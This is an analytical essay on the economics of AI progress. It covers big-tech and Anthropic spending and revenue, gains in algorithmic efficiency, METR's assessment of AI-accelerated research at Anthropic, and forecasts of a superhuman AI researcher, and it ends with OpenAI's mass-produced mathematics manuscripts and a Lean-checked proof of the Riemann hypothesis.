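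Google's parent company, Alphabet, now plans to spend up to $205 billion on infrastructure in one year, and the head of its AI laboratory talks about the foothills of the singularity. So Sterling was wrong that nobody powerful would be interested. He was closer to the truth about the business model, because customers pay for help with programming or office work, not for a singularity. But a company can use the money from those sales to pursue one.

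### The rising price of a step

Chip factories show how expensive each step can become without progress stopping. Arthur Rock, one of Intel's first investors, observed that the cost of a factory was doubling about every four years, a pattern now called Rock's law. A leading factory cost around $14 billion in 2015, so at that rate one would cost about $94 billion today. Costs have actually risen more slowly. In 2025 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC budgeted $165 billion for six factories and some related buildings in Arizona, or less than $28 billion per factory.

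Chipmakers managed this partly because they sold more chips and partly because fewer companies shared the sales. More than 20 companies made the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still do. If 24 equal companies are reduced to three and total sales stay the same, each has eight times the sales, enough to cover 12 years of rising factory costs under Rock's law. Going from three companies to one would cover only about six more years. After that, a company's sales could grow only if total sales did.

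Prices have risen faster in AI. Epoch AI found that the cost of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every 13 months while their performance doubled every nine, so performance per dollar doubled only about every two and a half years. Counted in doublings, growth in spending, which is one of the terms in Kurzweil's model, accounted for nearly 70% of the growth in performance.

A single data centre can now cost more than a chip factory. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of one that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion. It also estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, far faster than chips have become cheaper.

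### Capital spending and cash

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 and plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, for a total of up to $828 billion. For comparison, the United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year. Some of the companies' spending is on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

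A company's free cash flow is the cash its operations bring in minus its capital spending. When it turns negative, the company has to use savings, borrow or sell shares. Epoch AI compared the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from 2023 to early 2026. Their capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by about 23%. At those rates, spending would catch up with cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

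| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 | When capital spending overtakes cash flow on Epoch AI's trend | Free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | About mid-2026 | Negative |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | Early 2027 | Negative |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | Third quarter of 2028 | Positive |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | Third quarter of 2027 | Negative |
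| SpaceX | Up to $88 billion | Not included | Negative |

Alphabet and Meta ran out of free cash flow earlier than the trend implied, although one quarter can be misleading.

All five companies in Epoch AI's study still make a profit, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its life. If a company pays $100 for chips that last five years, its cash falls by $100 at once, but its profit falls by only $20 a year. When spending grows quickly, most of the cost has not yet been deducted from profits, so healthy profits are weak evidence that the spending will pay off.

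Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have also promised to spend far more. By late October 2026, their commitments exceeded $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count reported by the Chinese news site Ifeng in *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026). About $1.3 trillion is for future leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its figure a year earlier. Meta has committed more than $800 billion, some of it in lease payments that last up to 30 years.

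The total mixes near-term orders with payments due decades from now and includes some unrelated purchases, such as content licences. It leaves out existing debts and leases. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) gives a similar figure from Morgan Stanley, about $3 trillion for seven companies, plus $770 billion of debts and leases already on their balance sheets. Adding the two totals would count much of the same spending twice.

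### Customers' money and investors' money

Most of the money the big technology companies invest in AI still comes from customers, often those of their other businesses. Advertisers supply most of the revenue at Alphabet and Meta, and shoppers supply much of Amazon's. People who never use a chatbot help to pay for AI whenever they buy an advertised product. This weakens the economic objection, because returns from older, widely adopted technologies can fund advances in AI for some time.

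Revenue from AI is growing too. Alphabet's cloud revenue rose 82% in a year, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry* (2026). But some of the cloud companies' largest customers depend on investors. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in unfilled orders at the main cloud companies. Some of those cloud companies have also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, so part of the money they invest comes back to them as payment for cloud services.

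Anthropic's accounts show how quickly the balance between customer and investor funding can change. We can calculate how much of its operating costs its customers covered from its latest results, given in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and from reports on its earlier results, quoted in Tsai (2026), *Anthropic S-1*.

| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Share of operating costs covered by customers |
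|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | −$2.1 billion | 36% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | 74% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | 109% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | 97% |

Operating costs include research, so by 2026 Anthropic's customers were paying for nearly all of its current work. Its third-quarter net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that came from an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that investors can exchange for shares, and the notes rose in value with the company.

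MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charges for the amount of text and data its models process, and less from subscriptions. A company that buys access but rarely uses it therefore adds little. A surge in revenue based mainly on use is hard to reconcile with surveys in which the typical worker's time savings barely changed. Perhaps a small number of programmers and firms running AI agents use far more than everyone else.

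Anthropic's revenue still looks small next to the about $895 billion it has committed to future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That commitment equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Revenue growth also slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and lower prices reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

Investors were willing to cover the gap. Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares in November in the largest initial public offering in history, passing the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the market briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. If that growth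 continued, the $81.3 billion would pay for less than a year of computing without revenue from customers.

OpenAI started from a similar position. The Information reported that the company had revenue of $4.3 billion and an operating loss of $7.8 billion in the first half of 2025, so its customers also covered about 36% of its costs. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that annualised revenue had grown from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Its computing capacity had grown by almost the same factor, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. Revenue that grows as fast as computing capacity is encouraging for investors, but it doesn't reduce the need for outside money if the company has to build the capacity first.

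The established companies also rely more on investors and lenders than they used to. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity and that Amazon and Nvidia sold bonds. SentiSense's *Big Tech's $3 Trillion Hidden AI Commitments Spotlight Investment Surge* puts large technology companies' investment-grade borrowing at $194 billion in the first half of 2026, and forecasts that borrowing will reach about a third of capital spending for the year. Oracle told investors that its free cash flow would not recover until 2028.

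Much of this money goes to Nvidia. Xinhua reported in November that the chipmaker's revenue in its latest quarter was $115.8 billion, double the figure a year earlier, and its net income was $65.3 billion. Because more than half of its revenue was profit, Nvidia could cut prices a long way before losing money if funders became less generous. Selling at cost would let the same budget buy up to about 2.3 times as many chips, but Nvidia could make that cut only once.

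### How many more doublings

The table shows how many years spending would take to reach each level if it kept growing at these rates. The starting point is the $740 billion that the four largest spenders plan for 2026. The assumptions are that their combined revenue is $1.9 trillion and grows by 15.5% a year, the average growth rate that Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026) gives for 2026, and that world output is $125 trillion and grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation.

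| Yearly spending reaches | If it doubles every year | If it grows 70% a year | If it grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the four companies' revenue | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| All of their revenue | 1.7 | 2.4 | 8.0 |
| 1% of world output | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 5% of world output | 3.3 | 4.4 | 10.0 |
| 10% of world output | 4.4 | 5.9 | 13.2 |

Total investment, including houses, roads and factories, is about a quarter of world output. If four companies invested 5% of world output, they would account for a fifth of the world's investment. That could happen, but only if other borrowers borrowed less or savers saved much more. British spending on railway building reached about 7% of national income in 1847 and then fell sharply.

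The calculation leaves out other spenders, including Oracle, Chinese companies and governments, so spending would reach the limits somewhat sooner. AI could delay that by making the world economy grow much faster. If it doesn't, spending can't keep growing by 70% a year far into the 2030s. Even a tenfold error in the starting figure would change the dates by only about five years.

If spending reached a ceiling, it would continue but stop growing. If the companies levelled off at 5% of world output, they would still each year invest more than eight times the share they invest today. In Kurzweil's equations, a level budget still produces exponential progress, but nothing faster.

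Sales of AI computing power already seem to be growing more slowly than at the start of the boom. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The sixfold rate was probably never sustainable, because it followed a jump in demand after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI also found some signs of a further slowdown, but these could be chance or a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

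If spending on chips has grown about 70% a year, as total capital spending has, then computing per dollar has improved roughly 1.5-fold a year, which accounts for the rest of the 2.5-fold growth. Once budgets stopped growing, new computing capacity would still grow by about 50% a year, doubling every 21 months, but this is much slower than AI developers are used to.

### Whether the next step needs more money

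Better methods can make up for some of the missing chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that progress in algorithms has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He says the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. xAI used about five times that number for its Grok 4 model in 2025.

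Kaplan's statement doesn't cover every model. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Claude Fable and Mythos, may have used more. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Researchers disagree about how fast methods are improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues (2025), estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about six each year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that better training techniques and data produce about a threefold gain each year.

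Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this by training small models with public recipes and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these improvements made training about 1.9 times as efficient each year.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Gain after five years with no extra computing |
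|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | about 7,800-fold |
| Epoch AI | 3-fold | 243-fold |
| Patel and Han | 1.9-fold | about 24-fold |

Patel and Han's figure may be low because they used small models and only public methods. Some innovations help large models much more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes a hypothetical design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Anyone who stopped buying more computing power would miss some of these gains. Davidson thinks AI companies measure their progress often enough that this scale effect probably makes little difference to the case for an intelligence explosion, but he had to guess how they measure it.

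A cheap training run is only a small part of the cost of finding a better method. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. Anthropic spent roughly 70 times that on computing in one quarter. The rest went on running models for customers, experiments and other training. Better algorithms come from the experiments.

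We should be careful with the last column of the table, because researchers achieved those efficiency gains while their budgets were growing several-fold a year. If budgets froze, researchers would run fewer new experiments and might find improvements more slowly, as the history of Moore's law suggests. AI that does the research could offset that slowdown, but it also needs chips.

Some evidence suggests that models have recently been improving faster. OpenAI published a series showing how well its models predict text from the company's own codebase after pretraining alone. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. We can't tell from this kind of curve how much of the improvement came from better ideas and how much OpenAI bought with bigger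 training runs.

Rapid progress in methods also makes it harder to earn back what a model cost. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a rival can match a $1 billion model a year later for about $330 million, or for about $170 million if it improves sixfold. The original developer then has to cut its prices or release something better. As each step gets cheaper, innovation depends less on large funders, but those funders have less time to earn a return.

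### Funders who can do without ordinary users

Governments can pay for technology that few people will ever buy. The United States spent about $26 billion on the Apollo programme, which had no customers, and put people on the Moon in 1969. NASA then cancelled the last three planned landings as public interest and the budget shrank. Congress, like the governments behind Concorde, was willing to pay for a large step but not for an endless series of them.

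AI gives governments stronger reasons to continue, because it may give them better weapons, code-breakers and spies than their rivals. A government that fears a rival's progress may match the rival's spending, whether or not its citizens use AI at work. But to replace the $828 billion of private money, Washington would have to spend an extra sum almost as large as its defence budget. China's third national chip fund, created in 2024, has about $47 billion to invest over several years, or 6% of what the four American companies plan to spend this year.

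A government can fund AI by taxing workers and firms that don't use it, just as Alphabet can fund AI from advertising, so it can spend further ahead of adoption than most companies can. The limits on world output in the table would still apply, and voters might object long before spending reached them.

Private investors can wait too, if they expect a large enough payoff. Someone who invests $100 billion and wants 10% a year needs to get back $259 billion after ten years, or $673 billion after twenty. If they see a one-in-twenty chance of success within ten years, the payoff has to be about $5.2 trillion. Investors who take a singularity seriously may find that plausible, and their expected return then depends very little on how many offices use AI this year.

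The more completely a singularity changed the world, the less sure investors betting on one could be that their shares and contracts would still entitle them to anything. Anthropic's investors would also have little say in how the company used its success, because its seven co-founders keep 50.1% of shareholder votes and a separate trust appoints most of the board.

### If revenue disappoints

The consultants Bain & Company estimated that paying for the data centres would take about $2 trillion a year in AI revenue by 2030, according to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*, an article from deeplearning.ai. That is about thirty times Anthropic's present annual rate. Anthropic alone would reach it in a little over two years if it kept growing by 47% a quarter, or in about five if it only doubled every year. The target may therefore be reachable, but it leaves almost no room for the kind of slowdown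 that Anthropic has already had.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues lists disappointing revenue among the factors that could reduce investment and slow AI progress. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors were worried about AI spending, though a poor forecast from Intel also contributed. Three weeks later, investors still bought Anthropic's record share offering. The economist Aleksandar Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that heavy borrowing by technology companies could make loans more expensive for everyone else, and that trouble at these companies would spread well beyond them.

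Some spending would continue after a loss of confidence, because the companies have signed contracts that run for years. Some companies would have to keep paying for data centres they no longer wanted. Others might renegotiate, or go bankrupt and leave their landlords and lenders with the losses. The overshoot in Roman and Bertolotti's model might look like this in practice, with building continuing for a while after demand has fallen short.

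Somebody could then buy the chips cheaply, as the new owners of Iridium bought its satellites. But AI chips become outdated much faster than railways or telephone cables, so they could support progress only briefly before someone had to pay full price for new ones.

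## What is seen inside AI companies that use their own inventions

AI developers are the first users of their own models, so slow public adoption need not delay their next step. Their engineers can start using a model to build its successor as soon as training ends. If this produces large gains, the economic objection, at least for AI research, has to rest on the cost of each step.

### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

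The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published in June 2026. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared software. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic first released its programming tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

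Favaro and Clark say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and ignores quality. Because code is now easier to produce, people also take on work they would once have skipped. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. But the company would probably never have spent four years on it, so the fixes made its software more reliable but didn't save four years of work.

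Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined what the eightfold figure implies about research. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as deciding what to build, and each piece of code still needs as much of that other work as before. Even instant coding could then only double their output. An eightfold increase must mean that AI has sped up the other work too, or that engineers now put less thought into each line, and we can't tell which from the amount of code.

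In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the Claude Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about risk. Self-reported estimates also call for caution because programmers in METR's own trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

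### Research tasks, and what Claude cannot yet do

Anthropic's tests of research skill do not depend on how productive people feel.

| Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Make the code that trains a small AI model run faster | 3 times as fast (May 2025) | 52 times as fast (April 2026) |
| Finish the most open-ended programming tasks without correction | 26% (about November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
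| Suggest a better next step than a researcher who was about to take a detour | 51% (November 2025 model) | 64% (April 2026 model) |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code in the first test run four times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a gain in real training, because the figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code left. In the other two tests, a Claude model judged the results.

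In the third test, Claude could often improve on the researcher's decisions, but Anthropic had deliberately picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone wrong. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

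The company says Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. Favaro and Clark think this may matter less than it seems, because AI progress comes mostly from small improvements and rarely from great ideas. They also suggest that "research taste" may be another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires, but they admit it is unclear whether today's methods can produce it.

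### From one task to the whole

Suppose AI makes 80% of the work of building a model ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A project that took 100 days now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Computer engineers call this limit on the overall speedup Amdahl's law. The table shows the overall speedup in other cases.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share becomes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
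|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Once AI handles most of the work quickly, extending it to the remaining tasks helps more than making it faster at the tasks it already does. The calculation assumes that the steps happen one after another and that people don't move to the slow ones, so a company that reorganises well could do better.

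At Anthropic, Claude writes code faster than people can review it, so human review has become a bottleneck. Employees also produce more ideas than the company can pursue. AI can help with review, and Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to search for better algorithms, in May 2025. It sped up one calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. That calculation probably took up only about a twentieth of the training time. The 1% is small, but it is more useful than a count of lines of code because it measures a saving in the whole training process.

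OpenAI's evidence is closer to Anthropic's code counts. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that nearly all its engineers used its programming tool Codex and that they merged 70% more code changes a week. The figures from both companies are too old to show whether the companies now match Anthropic.

### METR's inspection

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to answer the harder question of whether all this activity speeds up AI progress as a whole. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's records and held about fifteen interviews. METR accepted no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models.

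METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

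Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gain look larger, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the current acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, holding Anthropic back. But it also reports METR's understanding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions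 to the most important parts of training on its own.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that it had seen more, but outsiders can't check whether the missing evidence supports the 80% figure.

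Anthropic has reasons both to exaggerate and to understate its progress, since high figures can attract regulators as well as investors. Fortune (2026) pointed out in June that *When AI builds itself* appeared just as the company was preparing to go public. Yet *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the company's August risk report described AI's acceleration of research as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version called it plausible that the company had passed that factor. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

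By early November, Anthropic's share prospectus included a similar warning. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes the prospectus's statement that the company "may imminently meet" its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the inspection, thinks the company has already crossed it.

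### Why a doubling would be a large effect

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Suppose growth in training compute and better software each used to supply half of all progress. To double the total while compute grows as before, software must contribute three times as much as it used to, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.

Finding better software takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model that Cotra uses, the two matter about equally, so software progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling software progress with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows a range of four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find, so researchers who have been moving fast for months need still more help to keep up the pace.

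Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models now multiply their labour by about twelve. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own estimate, but the agreement only weakly supports it, because people are poor judges of such gains and small changes to her assumptions change the estimate a lot. Her calculation explains how employees could be right about a tenfold gain at work while the company's models improve only twice as fast.

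### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in May, Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. After METR's report came out, a group of forecasters made a stronger prediction.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been. Attributing 80% of the extra speed in METR's figure of 1.9 to AI gives roughly the same result. They also forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", which by their definition happens when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

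| Method | Forecast for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match today's 1.7 | February 2027 |

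All six forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Most of the methods in the table depend on data from one company, so they are less independent than they look. The first, fourth and fifth use the recent acceleration directly, and the second relies on the kind of self-report that METR distrusts. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, METR's estimates of 1.1 and 2.9 imply AI-driven speed-ups of about 1.1 and 2.5. The estimate of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, implies about 1.3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so a speed-up of about 1.3 would be hardly surprising.

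The full model also performed badly before it produced the earliest date. In August, even its fastest version gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be sped up by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. The forecasters then kept only the unusual runs that matched this figure. Those runs could have reached the right number for the wrong reasons, and if so, the dates they predict are weak evidence.

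The group's record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, later revised to 75%. They now think reality is five months ahead of the scenario on the narrower question of how much AI speeds up AI research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them, but they changed them sharply less than three months later. Changing a forecast after a surprise is reasonable, but one revised estimate from METR could move the dates back again.

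### The decisions left to people

Even at Anthropic, people still choose the problems, decide how much computing power each project gets, test models for safety and approve releases. Each of these steps affects the speed of the loop differently.

Choosing which problems to work on becomes harder as AI generates more ideas, and each experiment still uses chips even when it takes almost no human time. If AI labour becomes cheap, chips become the scarcer input, so the people who approve computing budgets gain influence over the direction of research. They could hand the smaller decisions to AI, but a mistake about a large training run would waste far more money than a mistake about a few lines of code.

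Release decisions slow the loop much less, because employees can use a model for months before customers do. METR therefore dates Anthropic's models by when most employees got access to them. Delaying a release postpones income from customers, but staff can keep using the model to build its successor, so a company can speed up its research even if it keeps its best models to itself.

Safety testing slows the loop only if the company waits for the results before using a model internally. Outside reviews can easily arrive too late to slow it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July but came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If the pace of progress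 has doubled, those sixteen weeks brought as much change as thirty-two weeks used to.

A minimum time for these human steps would, by Ord's condition, rule out a mathematical singularity but still allow very fast progress. That minimum also depends on choices that companies can change. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that it will not slow down alone.

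Amodei worries that recursive self-improvement could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Some of his employees already describe a mild loss of understanding. One of them, quoted by Favaro and Clark, said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These employees build the technology and use it all day, so fast adoption has not kept them from losing track of it.

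### Paying for the loop

AI companies still need outside money to pay for chips, electricity and salaries. Mowshowitz describes recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", as the core of the company's business plan, and says Anthropic warns in its prospectus that rivals will win if it fails to achieve this. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that revenue from customers buys more computing power, which keeps the cycle going.

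Better AI only partly reduces this dependence. In Cotra's simple model, a hundredfold increase in research labour on a fixed stock of chips makes software progress ten times faster. Ten times as much labour and ten times as many chips would have the same effect, but the company would have to buy the chips. If experiments limit progress more than her model assumes, extra AI labour would achieve less and the company would need outside money sooner.

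But a company with large savings doesn't need customers to fund every step. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the share sale. If its spending on computing continued to grow fourfold a year from about $10 billion a quarter, that cash alone would cover computing until about November 2027. Most of the AI Futures Project's methods predict a superhuman AI researcher by then or soon after. If it arrives two years later than forecast, Anthropic will need much more money from customers or investors in the meantime.

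## Where people have already fallen behind or refused

People have fallen behind AI in parts of mathematics, software security and law, while some schools, politicians and companies have tried to hold it back. These cases show that people can fall behind or resist, but they don't show how common either is, because extreme cases attract the most attention.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems in mathematics. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), one contained a sign error and the other two relied on the construction in that manuscript.

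*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that each result took $100 to $1,000 worth of computing. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so if failures cost as much as successes, the total was $400,000 to $4 million. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

Reading the manuscripts takes much longer. Having two mathematicians spend a week each on every manuscript would take about 30 working years in total. That isn't much for a whole profession, but only a few specialists can follow any one of these papers. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton listed more than a dozen solved problems he cared about and expected the proofs to take months to check and digest. Another respondent, Roman Sauer, had already recognised a favourite trick of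 his own in the solutions to two very different problems.

Few people have put the results to use. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical applications but had no doubt that mathematicians would find some once they understood the new ideas. The invention is unused for now, but most pure mathematics has no practical use a few weeks after it appears. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, quotes mathematicians advising OpenAI who called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

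Unused inventions could accumulate here, despite the economic objection, because they cost so little to produce that they didn't have to earn anything. OpenAI needed a very expensive model to produce them, but it could develop that model for paying customers and use it for mathematics on the side.

### Accepting a proof before understanding it

Mathematicians normally accept a proof after specialists have read it. But nobody can personally check every result they rely on, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". A program called Lean can do the checking instead. The author writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small core program, the kernel, confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. Users need to trust only the kernel, not the proof's author, so the author can be an AI (Freer and Subramanian,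 *Lean*, 2026).

People still have to check that the code states the right theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a faulty version that allows zero. Because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false, and Lean would reject any proof of it. A faulty definition that makes a theorem trivially true is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a worthless proof.

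About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with such code, and in about 38 cases the code states a result from the paper other than its main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. By mid-November nobody had systematically compared the rest of the code with the papers, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the formal proofs and checking that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them.

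An even more extreme case followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code and no readable paper. At a thousand lines an hour, one person would need more than eight working years to read it. Yet *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the communities behind Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The check was quick partly because Mathlib already contained a trusted statement of the hypothesis.

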